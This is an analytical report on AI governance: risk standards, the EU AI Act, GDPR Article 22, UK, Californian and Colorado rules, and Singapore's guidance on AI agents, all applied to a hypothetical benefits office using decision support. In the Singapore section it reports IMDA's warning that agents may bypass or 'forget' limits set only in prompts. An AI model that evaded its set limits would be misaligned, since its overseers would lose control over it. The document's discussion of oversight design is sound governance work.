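The European Union's AI Act turns much of this approach into law for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Misuse might well include officials approving recommendations without reading the file, though Article 9 doesn't give that example.

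The order of preference resembles the one for medical devices. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then, where appropriate, add controls for the risks it can't eliminate. It must also give deployers, such as the benefits office, the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be acceptable.

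Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. This is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001's duty to plan an evaluation. A provider that sets a limit of 3% wrong recommendations before the test can't raise it to 6% after seeing the results.

However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The supplier of the benefits system must consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have, but it can't hire more officials or set their targets, so it has little control over the quality of review in a particular office. Article 6 defines which systems are high-risk, and Article 14 sets requirements for human oversight.

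### Narrow scope and human oversight in NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its list of options for responding to a risk is a shorter version of ISO's: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept.

NIST treats a system's scope and its oversight as separate matters. It says an organisation should specify and document a targeted scope of application, based on what the system can do and where it will operate, and should define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. According to NIST's accompanying playbook, a narrow scope makes risks easier to identify, measure and manage, and makes oversight easier too.

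A narrow scope can help reviewers but doesn't replace them. If the benefits office limits the system to housing benefit, its officials can learn the typical errors in one kind of case, and tests of their performance need to cover fewer situations.

Of the three things NIST recommends for oversight, assessment matters most for review. An office that has described its oversight process in detail but never examined how the process performs has done only the other two. The framework sets no minimum detection rate, though, so the office can't use it to decide whether 60% is enough.

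### Singapore's limits on AI agents

Singapore's framework gives the most concrete advice of these texts on enforcing a restriction. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, with feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. It also recommends making the agent follow a set procedure instead of planning every step itself, and preparing ways to take it offline and contain the damage if it malfunctions.

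Where possible, an organisation should build these limits into the system rather than only state them in the agent's instructions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" limits set only in a prompt. An instruction such as "never send a refusal without approval" is therefore a weaker safeguard than an account that can't send refusals. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding more monitoring or human review. Human review then helps make up for the weak limit, much as training does for imperfect design in medical devices.

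The framework also gives an example of restricting agents to what it calls decision support. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. The agents start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. They can't decide whether to accept a client or grant credit, and designated people must validate and approve the result.

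People check the work after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents, as well as at the end. A reviewer who sees only the finished memo may not realise that the agents misread a dividend statement. IMDA doesn't report how many mistakes the bank's reviewers find or miss, so the example shows that a regulator regards this design as good practice, but not that it lowers the error rate.

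IMDA also recommends denying an action by default if nobody is available to approve it, so that an application waits for the official. Treating silence as approval would be full automation, like the timed veto at level 6 of the ten-level scale.

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale, so it reserves human approval for significant points, such as irreversible actions and final decisions in high-risk fields. It recommends auditing the approvals to see whether people still exercise judgement, for example by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. These measures provide only warning signs, since people will also rarely override a very accurate agent. The organisation then has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

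### A checklist for restriction to decision support

None of these texts contains a complete test for decision support, so the checklist below combines their conditions. The combination is an inference, and the last column shows what comes from the texts and what the checklist adds.

| Condition | What the office should be able to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Which harm the restriction treats, and who suffers it | ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of consequences for individuals and society |
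| Enforced limit | The system can't put a decision into effect | IMDA recommends built-in limits; making them a condition of decision support is an inference |
| Tested effect | Officials prevent more harm than they add | ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 14971 call for checks that measures work; measuring *d* and *f* is an inference |
| Residual risk judged | The remaining errors meet criteria set in advance | ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 14971 and Article 9 |
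| New risks judged | The office has counted wrong overrides and considered delay and loss of skill | ISO 14971 has the general check and ISO/IEC 23894 mentions loss of skill; the other examples are inferences |
| Owner | A named person can change or stop the arrangement | ISO/IEC 23894 advises identifying people with authority over AI risks; the power to stop the system is an inference |
| Monitoring | The office keeps checking both the system and the officials | ISO 14971 and IMDA |
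| Trigger for review | Specific changes reopen the assessment | IMDA lists triggers such as model updates and changes in context; including the officials' workload is an inference |

The 2009 edition of ISO 31000 defined a risk owner as someone "with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". The 2018 edition dropped the definition, but ISO/IEC 23894 still applies the vocabulary the definition came from. An official who gets the blame for a wrong refusal but can't slow the work down or question the system has accountability without authority, so they aren't the risk owner.

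An office that meets the standards records the risk in its register as wrong decisions on eligibility, especially refusals of people who qualify. The system's account can only write a recommendation into the file. Before launch, testers tried to release a letter from that account and could not.

The office also gave its officials 2,000 test files for which it knew the right answers. The system was wrong on 100, and the officials corrected 60 of those. They spoiled 19 of the 1,900 correct outputs. This left 59 wrong decisions instead of 100, which corresponds to 295 in 10,000. The office had set its limit at 350 before the test. (How to design such a test, and how far to trust it, is a question in its own right.)

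The head of the benefits department, who can hire more officials or switch the system off, accepted the result in writing after considering the spoiled outputs and the extra waiting time. Each month, the office rechecks a sample of decisions, including some where the official agreed with the system. A new model, a new tax form, a rise in errors above the limit, or a cut in the time per file reopens the assessment.

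The last condition matters even when a model update improves the system. If the supplier lowers the system's error rate to 1%, the system alone will make 100 wrong decisions in 10,000, but review by the same officials will leave 139. Because 139 is still well below the limit of 350, the office might not notice that review now adds errors unless the update requires a new test.

In the office that fails, the written policy is "A human makes every decision." But the system's account can release letters, and staff rely on a setting that normally prevents this. Officials have an "approve all" button and three minutes per file. Nobody has tested how many errors they catch or add. The risk register rates wrong refusals as "low" risk because of human review, and the monthly report counts completed files.

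This office has named a risk but met almost none of the other conditions. Its officials might still be excellent, since the checklist assesses what an office can justify, not how many people it wrongly refuses. But until the office tests its officials, it has no basis for recording a lower risk than the system would pose alone. At an error rate of 5%, the system alone would make 500 wrong decisions in 10,000.

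The agency could fix part of the problem in an afternoon by removing the AI system's permission to release letters. It could then truthfully claim to have avoided one risk, that of a fault sending thousands of refusals overnight without an official's approval. The risk register's entry for wrong refusals would have to stay unchanged, and the "approve all" button would still let an official send the same letters with one click.

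## Does a human decision-maker take a system out of the strictest rules in Europe?

In the European Union, the answer depends on the law. The AI Act regulates a system according to its purpose, so a tool that recommends refusing benefits is in the Act's high-risk class even if an official decides every case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a strict rule for decisions based solely on automated processing, which doesn't apply when an official genuinely makes the decision. The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the GDPR rule and has no equivalent of the AI Act.

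### The system's purpose determines its class

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, in eight areas that include education, employment, law enforcement and essential public benefits. One listed use is evaluating whether a person qualifies for such a benefit, so the benefits system starts out on the list.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system belongs on the high-risk list depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Human involvement can't change that purpose, so it doesn't affect the classification. For example, a supplier can't make a system low-risk by requiring an official to approve each refusal. This makes sense because the rules already require human oversight of high-risk systems, and if adding it took a system out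 of that class, the requirement would apply only to suppliers who hadn't met it.

The supplier's instructions, contracts and advertising help to establish the intended purpose. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help if the rest of the supplier's material promotes them. For example, the exclusion wouldn't help a company that sells a general document assistant if its brochure showed the assistant assessing a benefit claim. The benefits office could also take on a supplier's legal duties, for example by taking a general chatbot that wasn't high-risk and using it to judge eligibility.

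The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a privacy software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not seem to have done so, and the examples below may still change.

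The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use by then generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office installs its system in early 2027 and the design stays the same, it may have more than three years before the rules apply.

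### Four exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a supplier exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions. Such a system typically does not materially influence the decision, which under the Act means that it does not affect the decision's substance and thereby its outcome. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

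Narrow procedural tasks can be exempt. In the Commission's example, software scans visa files, converts the documents to text, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", hid some of them or suggested next steps. Software that spots incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them could also qualify. So the benefits system could probably flag a missing payslip and remain exempt, but it would lose the exemption if it scored an applicant 35 out of 100 for likely eligibility.

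A supplier can also exempt a system that improves work a person has already finished. Such a system might convert an approved decision into an accessible format or flag contradictions in it. It must not produce a substantially different result, and its improvements must not change anyone's rights or economic position. How this limit applies to flagging contradictions isn't clear, since the main reason to flag one in a refusal is that the refusal may be wrong. Presumably the official, rather than the software, would have to reopen the case.

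The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions gives the software a larger role. The European Commission describes a tool that analyses eligibility checks that officials have already completed and flags where they depart from earlier practice in similar cases. An official or quality controller then re-examines the evidence behind the original assessment and decides whether the discrepancy matters. The tool can't propose outcomes for live cases or derive criteria from old decisions to make a new assessment. Human review matters for this exemption, but the official assesses the case before the AI checks the work, which is the reverse of ordinary decision support.

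The remaining exemption covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and linking documents before the assessment begins.

### Citing the law and recommending an outcome

A tool can inform an official's decision and still count as preparatory. The European Commission gives the example of a system that provides an official deciding on public benefits with the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and perhaps internal guidelines. This system could be exempt because it supplies general information and doesn't evaluate the case. If it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation, the Commission considers its role decisive, even though an official still makes the decision.

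This distinction makes sense because an official who receives the wrong legal provision still has to apply it to the applicant's circumstances, and may notice that it doesn't fit. A system that recommends refusal has already applied the law, so the official can accept the recommendation without repeating that work.

But general information can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the system cites the income limit for housing benefit but leaves out an exception for carers. An official who doesn't know about the exception might refuse every carer above the limit. The exemption depends mainly on the kind of output the system produces, which is an imperfect guide to how much the system influences officials.

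A supplier can't avoid this by showing that its system's recommendations do little harm. The European Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions. Evidence that officials override half of the recommendations, or that the system is wrong in only 1% of cases, therefore wouldn't exempt the system. This makes the rule easier to apply before anyone has used the system, but it puts a well-tested recommendation tool in the same class as a poor one.

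### Profiling and linked systems

None of the exemptions apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. An eligibility score based on an applicant's income and past claims would almost certainly count. According to the European Commission, merely classifying people by age, sex or height doesn't necessarily count, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

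The exclusion also applies to profiling of staff. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it cannot be exempt. A benefits office that used AI to identify careless reviewers might have the same problem. It would be safer to look for patterns across the whole office, or to have a person assess the reviewers.

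Suppliers can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs either. If the programs' joint output materially influences decisions about individuals, the European Commission treats them as a single system, and a program that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that work together. If one program finds payslips, a second extracts the income figures and a third uses those figures to recommend an outcome, all three would be high-risk. A separate program that removes duplicates from the office's archive could stay exempt if its output isn't used for the recommendation.

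### What Article 14 requires

For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable those people to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions;
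- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the office itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

However, Article 14 doesn't generally require decision support. A system that refuses applications by itself could comply if a supervisor can detect faults, reverse refusals and stop the system. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for some police and border uses.

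The provision on automation bias is also fairly weak, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily stop people from acting on it. The human resources and banking professionals in the experiment described earlier followed biased advice as often as fair advice, despite a warning. Even if the benefits office trained its officials about automation bias and gave them an override button, they might still miss most of the system's wrong refusals. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate that would reveal this.

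Technical standards may eventually make the requirement more precise. A supplier that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development.

Public authorities will also have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they start using it, and describe how people will oversee it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for this assessment. The benefits office could use the assessment to report how many errors its officials caught in a test, since readers would learn little about whether the oversight works from a description of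 only the officials' training and the override button.

### When a human takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Refusing someone a benefit has such effects. The Court of Justice treats the right as a prohibition, so applicants don't have to invoke it.

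There are three exceptions. A solely automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The benefits office would probably need an authorising law, because it has no contract with its applicants, and people who need the money for rent are hardly free to refuse consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

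The official's involvement matters because of the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidelines on automated decisions that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. An official who reads the file and is free to approve an application against the system's advice would normally meet this standard, but one who clicks "approve all" would not.

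If an official's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, the GDPR's special rule on automated decisions, the office still has to follow the rest of the regulation. It needs a legal basis for using applicants' data, must keep the data accurate, and must generally give applicants access to it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Sometimes a score effectively determines the outcome, even though another organisation makes the formal decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

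In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection that could leave the applicant unable to get an explanation of the score from anyone. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

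The ruling makes it less likely that a human sign-off will take a system out of Article 22. If the benefits office bought scores from an outside agency and nearly always refused people with low ones, calculating the score could itself be the decision that the law regulates. It is less clear how the ruling applies when the office runs the scoring system itself, because only one organisation is involved. But the office would find it hard to argue that its officials were meaningfully involved if they simply followed the score.

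The Court didn't say how often someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high agreement rate would suggest strong reliance but wouldn't prove it, since careful officials also agree with an accurate system nearly every time. An office that wants to show that its people make the decisions should have evidence of what they examine, how they handle wrong recommendations, and how often they agree with the system.

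The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act didn't change the GDPR. In November 2025, the Commission had separately proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The proposal lists when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. An organisation that relies on the contract exception should check what happened to the proposal. For the benefits office, the main question would still be whether an official really makes the decision.

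### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D replaced its Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how much it relied on profiling to reach the decision.

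Older AI guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gives a fuller idea of what this might mean. Under it, reviewers should actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They should weigh and interpret it, consider all the available input data and take account of other factors, and they need the authority and competence to reject it. The regulator wrote this under the previous rules, but it still helps distinguish deciding from rubber-stamping. The government can also make regulations under Article 22D that specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

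Organisations have less need to avoid the British rules, which allow most solely automated decisions. Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B sets tighter limits for sensitive data, including health records. With these safeguards, the benefits office might therefore be able to fully automate decisions on housing benefit, but have much more trouble automating those on disability benefit, which involve health records.

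Applicants can lose some of these protections when an official is involved. If the office automates its refusals and complies with Article 22C, a refused applicant can ask for a human to look at the case. If an official instead makes the decision after a brief but meaningful review, the applicant can still use any ordinary appeal but has no right under Article 22C to a second look. If the official's review is meaningless, the applicant should have the Article 22C rights, but the office might not tell them so if it believes its officials are deciding the cases.

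### The benefits system under these rules

The table shows how these rules would apply to several versions of the benefits system, assuming that the office is a public authority and that its decisions significantly affect applicants. The entries are inferences from the law and the draft guidelines, so a regulator or court might disagree with some of them.

| What happens | EU AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | UK Articles 22A–22D |
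|---|---|---|---|
| The system finds documents, and an official assesses the claim | May be exempt if it doesn't rank documents or feed a recommendation | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |
| The system cites the relevant rules, and an official applies them | May be exempt | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |
| The system scores the applicant's likely eligibility | High-risk; profiling rules out an exemption | May apply if officials draw strongly on the score | Apply if officials have no meaningful involvement |
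| The system recommends refusal, and an official examines the file before deciding | High-risk | Probably doesn't apply | Probably don't apply |
| The system recommends refusal, and an official approves recommendations in bulk | High-risk | Probably applies | Probably apply |
| The system refuses the applicant itself | High-risk | Applies; the office probably needs an authorising law | Apply; generally allowed with safeguards, but stricter for health data |

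The supplier can determine a system's class under the AI Act before selling it, but whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether officials examine each file or approve recommendations in bulk. If managers later cut the time for each file from ten minutes to one, the office could start making solely automated decisions without changing the software.

### Are the exemptions too narrow?

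Narrow exemptions stop suppliers from avoiding regulation through token human review. If a human signature were enough, the supplier of an inaccurate system could avoid the duties on testing, documentation and oversight by adding an approval screen. Less regulated systems would then tend to end up in the least careful offices. Even genuine review can leave many errors uncorrected, as it does in the benefits office.

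Suppliers also decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, so they have a reason to interpret vague conditions in their own favour. Authorities can later reclassify a system and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but by then the system may have been used to decide people's claims for months. A fairly simple rule against exempting recommendations makes misclassification less likely.

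However, Osborne Clarke warns that the exemptions may be narrower than many suppliers expect and that they come with duties. Before selling an exempt system, the supplier must write an assessment that describes the system's purpose, explains which condition it meets and shows that it doesn't profile anyone. The supplier must also register the system in an EU database. This is a lot of paperwork for a small company whose program only removes duplicate documents and poses very little risk.

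The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept the requirement to register. Suppliers no longer have to enter a summary of their reasons for claiming the exemption, although authorities can still request the full assessment. This saves suppliers a little work but makes it harder for applicants and researchers to spot a doubtful claim.

The burden might matter more for useful tools that narrowly miss an exemption. Suppose a program compares an applicant's declared income with tax records and flags any conflict for the official. The official still has to work out the reason for the conflict, but the program might count as evaluating the case. A supplier that wanted to be sure of an exemption could remove this feature, and officials would then probably miss more errors.

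The AI Act also gives suppliers little reason to prefer decision support, because a system that recommends refusals is in the same class as one that issues them. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives them some reason by restricting decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved. The British rules give them less, since they allow full automation in more cases.

The case for narrow exemptions seems stronger for systems that recommend whether someone should receive a benefit, because the consequences can be serious and the supplier can't know how carefully each office will check the advice. The objection is stronger for tools that only point out a discrepancy, where lighter duties might be better than either a full exemption or the full high-risk rules. The Act already lets small companies provide simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments extended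 this to somewhat larger companies, but this relief depends on the company's size, not on how much the tool does.

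## Does a human decision-maker take a system out of the rules in North America?

In California, having a human decision-maker often takes a system out of the rules. In Colorado, it helps only if the organisation can show that the person did more than follow the system. Under US medical device law, the answer depends on whether a clinician can check the software's advice, while Canada's rules for federal departments cover even systems that only make recommendations. The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22 of the GDPR, so a hiring tool that an employer uses in both Denver and Los Angeles may be regulated in only one of them.

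### California's test of human involvement

California's rules are regulations under the state's consumer privacy act, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. This happens when a business uses the system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, they must:

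- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The rules don't cover decisions about public benefits, and they apply only to businesses that are fairly large or that handle a lot of personal data, so a lender whose system scores loan applicants is a better example than the benefits office. A loan officer who understands what a score of 35 means, reads the applicant's pay records and is free to lend anyway would take the system outside the rules. If the officer saw only the score, the system would stay under the rules, because the officer wouldn't have looked at any other relevant information.

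A lender has good reason to stay outside the rules. If they apply, it must tell applicants about the system before collecting their data and explain on request how the system produced its output. With some exceptions, it must also let applicants either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The lender has none of these duties if it employs loan officers who meet the three conditions.

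This seems reasonable when the officers really analyse each application. The test requires more than a person's presence or signature, but it sets no minimum time per application and has no presumption against the lender. The lender is the first to judge whether its own officers are involved. If it decides they are, it doesn't have to send the notice, so an applicant might never learn that a score existed and would have little chance to challenge that judgement.

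As introduced, California's SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and would require a person to verify the system's output independently. It followed a similar bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 947's status and wording may have changed since it was introduced, so employers would need to check both before planning around it.

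### Colorado also covers systems that guide or assist

In Colorado, a system that only recommends still falls within the legal definition of automated decision-making technology. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this as technology that processes personal data and produces output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. It replaced a broader AI law from 2024 that had never taken effect.

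The Act covers only systems that materially influence a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal ("de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or recommending what to do with them. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, and neither do tools used only to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. Finding an applicant's payslips is probably outside the Act's scope, but scoring the applicant 35 out of 100 is probably within it. This distinction resembles the one in the EU AI Act's exemptions.

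Unlike California's rules, the Act covers public benefits, including decisions on eligibility and renewal. Its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which clearly includes a company that runs a benefits programme under contract but less clearly includes a government office. The Colorado examples here therefore assume that a contractor runs the benefits office.

The Act also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. A system like Michigan's MIDAS, which wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, might therefore be outside the Act, even though its mistakes were at least as harmful as wrong refusals.

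If the Act covers the contractor's system, the contractor must tell applicants that it uses the system. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant, it must explain in plain language what role the system played. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

A person can enter the process at two points. If an official makes the original decision, the system may fall outside the Act. If the Act still applies, a refused applicant can ask for what it calls meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's main limitations and the principal factors behind it. An official who sees only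 a score of 35, and not how the system arrived at it, couldn't carry out this review.

### The presumption that a score mattered

The contractor will want to argue that its officials make up their own minds. Rules that the Colorado attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make this harder to claim without proof. They presume that a system's score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text.

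The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes showing that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the system's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had the necessary expertise in the subject.

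A decision that departs from the system's output is also relevant evidence.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The rules still presume that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this presumption, but only with evidence of the review. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal." A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no such evidence.

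For the benefits contractor, useful evidence might include a log showing that an official opened the payslips and tenancy agreement, spent ten minutes on the file and wrote down how they calculated the applicant's income. But if the log shows that officials typically spend three minutes on 40-page files, the contractor will struggle to argue that the officials had enough time.

### How large a role may the output play?

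How much evidence the contractor needs depends on what counts as a minimal factor. The Colorado Department of Law sought public comment on two standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August. Under Standard 1, a factor would be minimal only if its impact on the outcome was trifling, trivial or incidental, not just because something else mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor would be minimal if it wasn't a substantial factor in the decision, and the output could count as minimal if independent information played a significantly larger role.

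Suppose an official finds from the payslips that an applicant's income is well above the limit, then feels reassured by the low score. Under Standard 1, the system would probably be covered unless the reassurance made practically no difference. Under Standard 2, the contractor could argue that the payslips played a much larger role than the score. The department chose Standard 2 for its October draft, which makes it easier for organisations with careful reviewers to stay outside the Act.

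A record of the official's own judgement from before the output became available is listed as evidence under Standard 1, but it would be useful under either standard. An office could build this into its software by showing the score only after the official has entered a provisional decision. The official would then have to do the whole assessment unaided, so the office would save little time, but the record would be much more convincing than a statement written after an applicant complained.

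If the contractor rebuts the presumption, the applicant loses the Act's notice, explanation and right to reconsideration, and has to rely on whatever ordinary appeal exists, much as in the UK.

### Objections from business and consumer groups

Business groups think the October draft's presumption of material influence goes too far. The presumption applied if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) supported Standard 2 but argued that the presumption confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw wrote that it would apply even to a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, so the rule "penalizes accuracy".

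Crenshaw is right that agreement with an accurate system is poor evidence of influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence. The contractor knows how long its officials spend on each file and what they read, while a refused applicant knows neither, so it makes sense to put the burden on the contractor. The objection is stronger when applied to the time spent on documentation, because an organisation with excellent reviewers has to document their work as thoroughly as one with poor reviewers, and it could have spent some of that time on the files.

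Crenshaw also warned that the presumption would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions. This could happen if proving review cost more than complying with Colorado's Act. An employer might decide to send every notice, offer reconsideration to the few candidates who ask, and let the software do the rest. The Act doesn't generally prohibit this.

Managers might also encourage officials to override the system more often, because a decision that departs from its output counts as evidence of independent thought. If the system is accurate, this could easily add more errors than it removes. Overrides in other cases are also weak evidence of whether the official thought independently about the case in question.

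The Chamber wanted the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as an income threshold, because such tools exercise no discretion. That description fits a correct calculation from correct data, but an applicant might still need an explanation and a chance to correct the data, because applying the threshold to last year's income can give the wrong answer.

Consumer advocates had the opposite complaint. In a joint comment on the draft, the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, called the proposed rules a positive step but said organisations could use some provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". Standard 2 is an obvious candidate for this criticism because it lets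 a score affect a decision without triggering the Act if other information mattered much more. Applicants near the borderline may need protection most, since a fairly small influence can change their result.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also objected to the short preparation time and to possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months to prepare after the final rules are published. The department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this doesn't bind it later.

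### Adopted rules, but no enforcement yet

According to Staney, the attorney general had adopted the rules by the start of December 2026, but they weren't yet final. Besides the presumption, the rules cover decisions about existing loans and debts and set out when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that accepts a request must confirm it within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Under the wording Staney quotes, AI "may not assist" with the review. The benefits contractor therefore couldn't meet this duty by running the file through the system again and giving a second official the new recommendation.

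Penalties may be delayed even after the Act takes effect on 1 January. The AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 law in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge barred penalties and investigations for alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The judge issued this order in April, before the legislature replaced the law, but Staney reports that it still delays enforcement. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* adds that the attorney general had said he didn't intend to enforce the old law or any replacement until the rulemaking was over.

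xAI hasn't run out of time to make its request. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave it 28 days from the "final adoption" of rules under the 2024 law or any law that replaces it. If the adoption on 19 November started the clock, the deadline is 17 December. If the clock starts only when the rules become final, it will be later.

Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case, organisations will have 60 days to fix a violation, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue. An organisation could reasonably expect few penalties in early 2027. But it must keep records of its decisions for at least three years, and if it doesn't record how an official decided a case in January, it can't honestly create that evidence later.

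### Medical software whose advice a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many kinds of software. Manufacturers of riskier devices generally need its clearance or approval before they sell them. Congress took some decision support software out of this system in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The software must meet all four criteria:

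1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
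4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about an individual patient.

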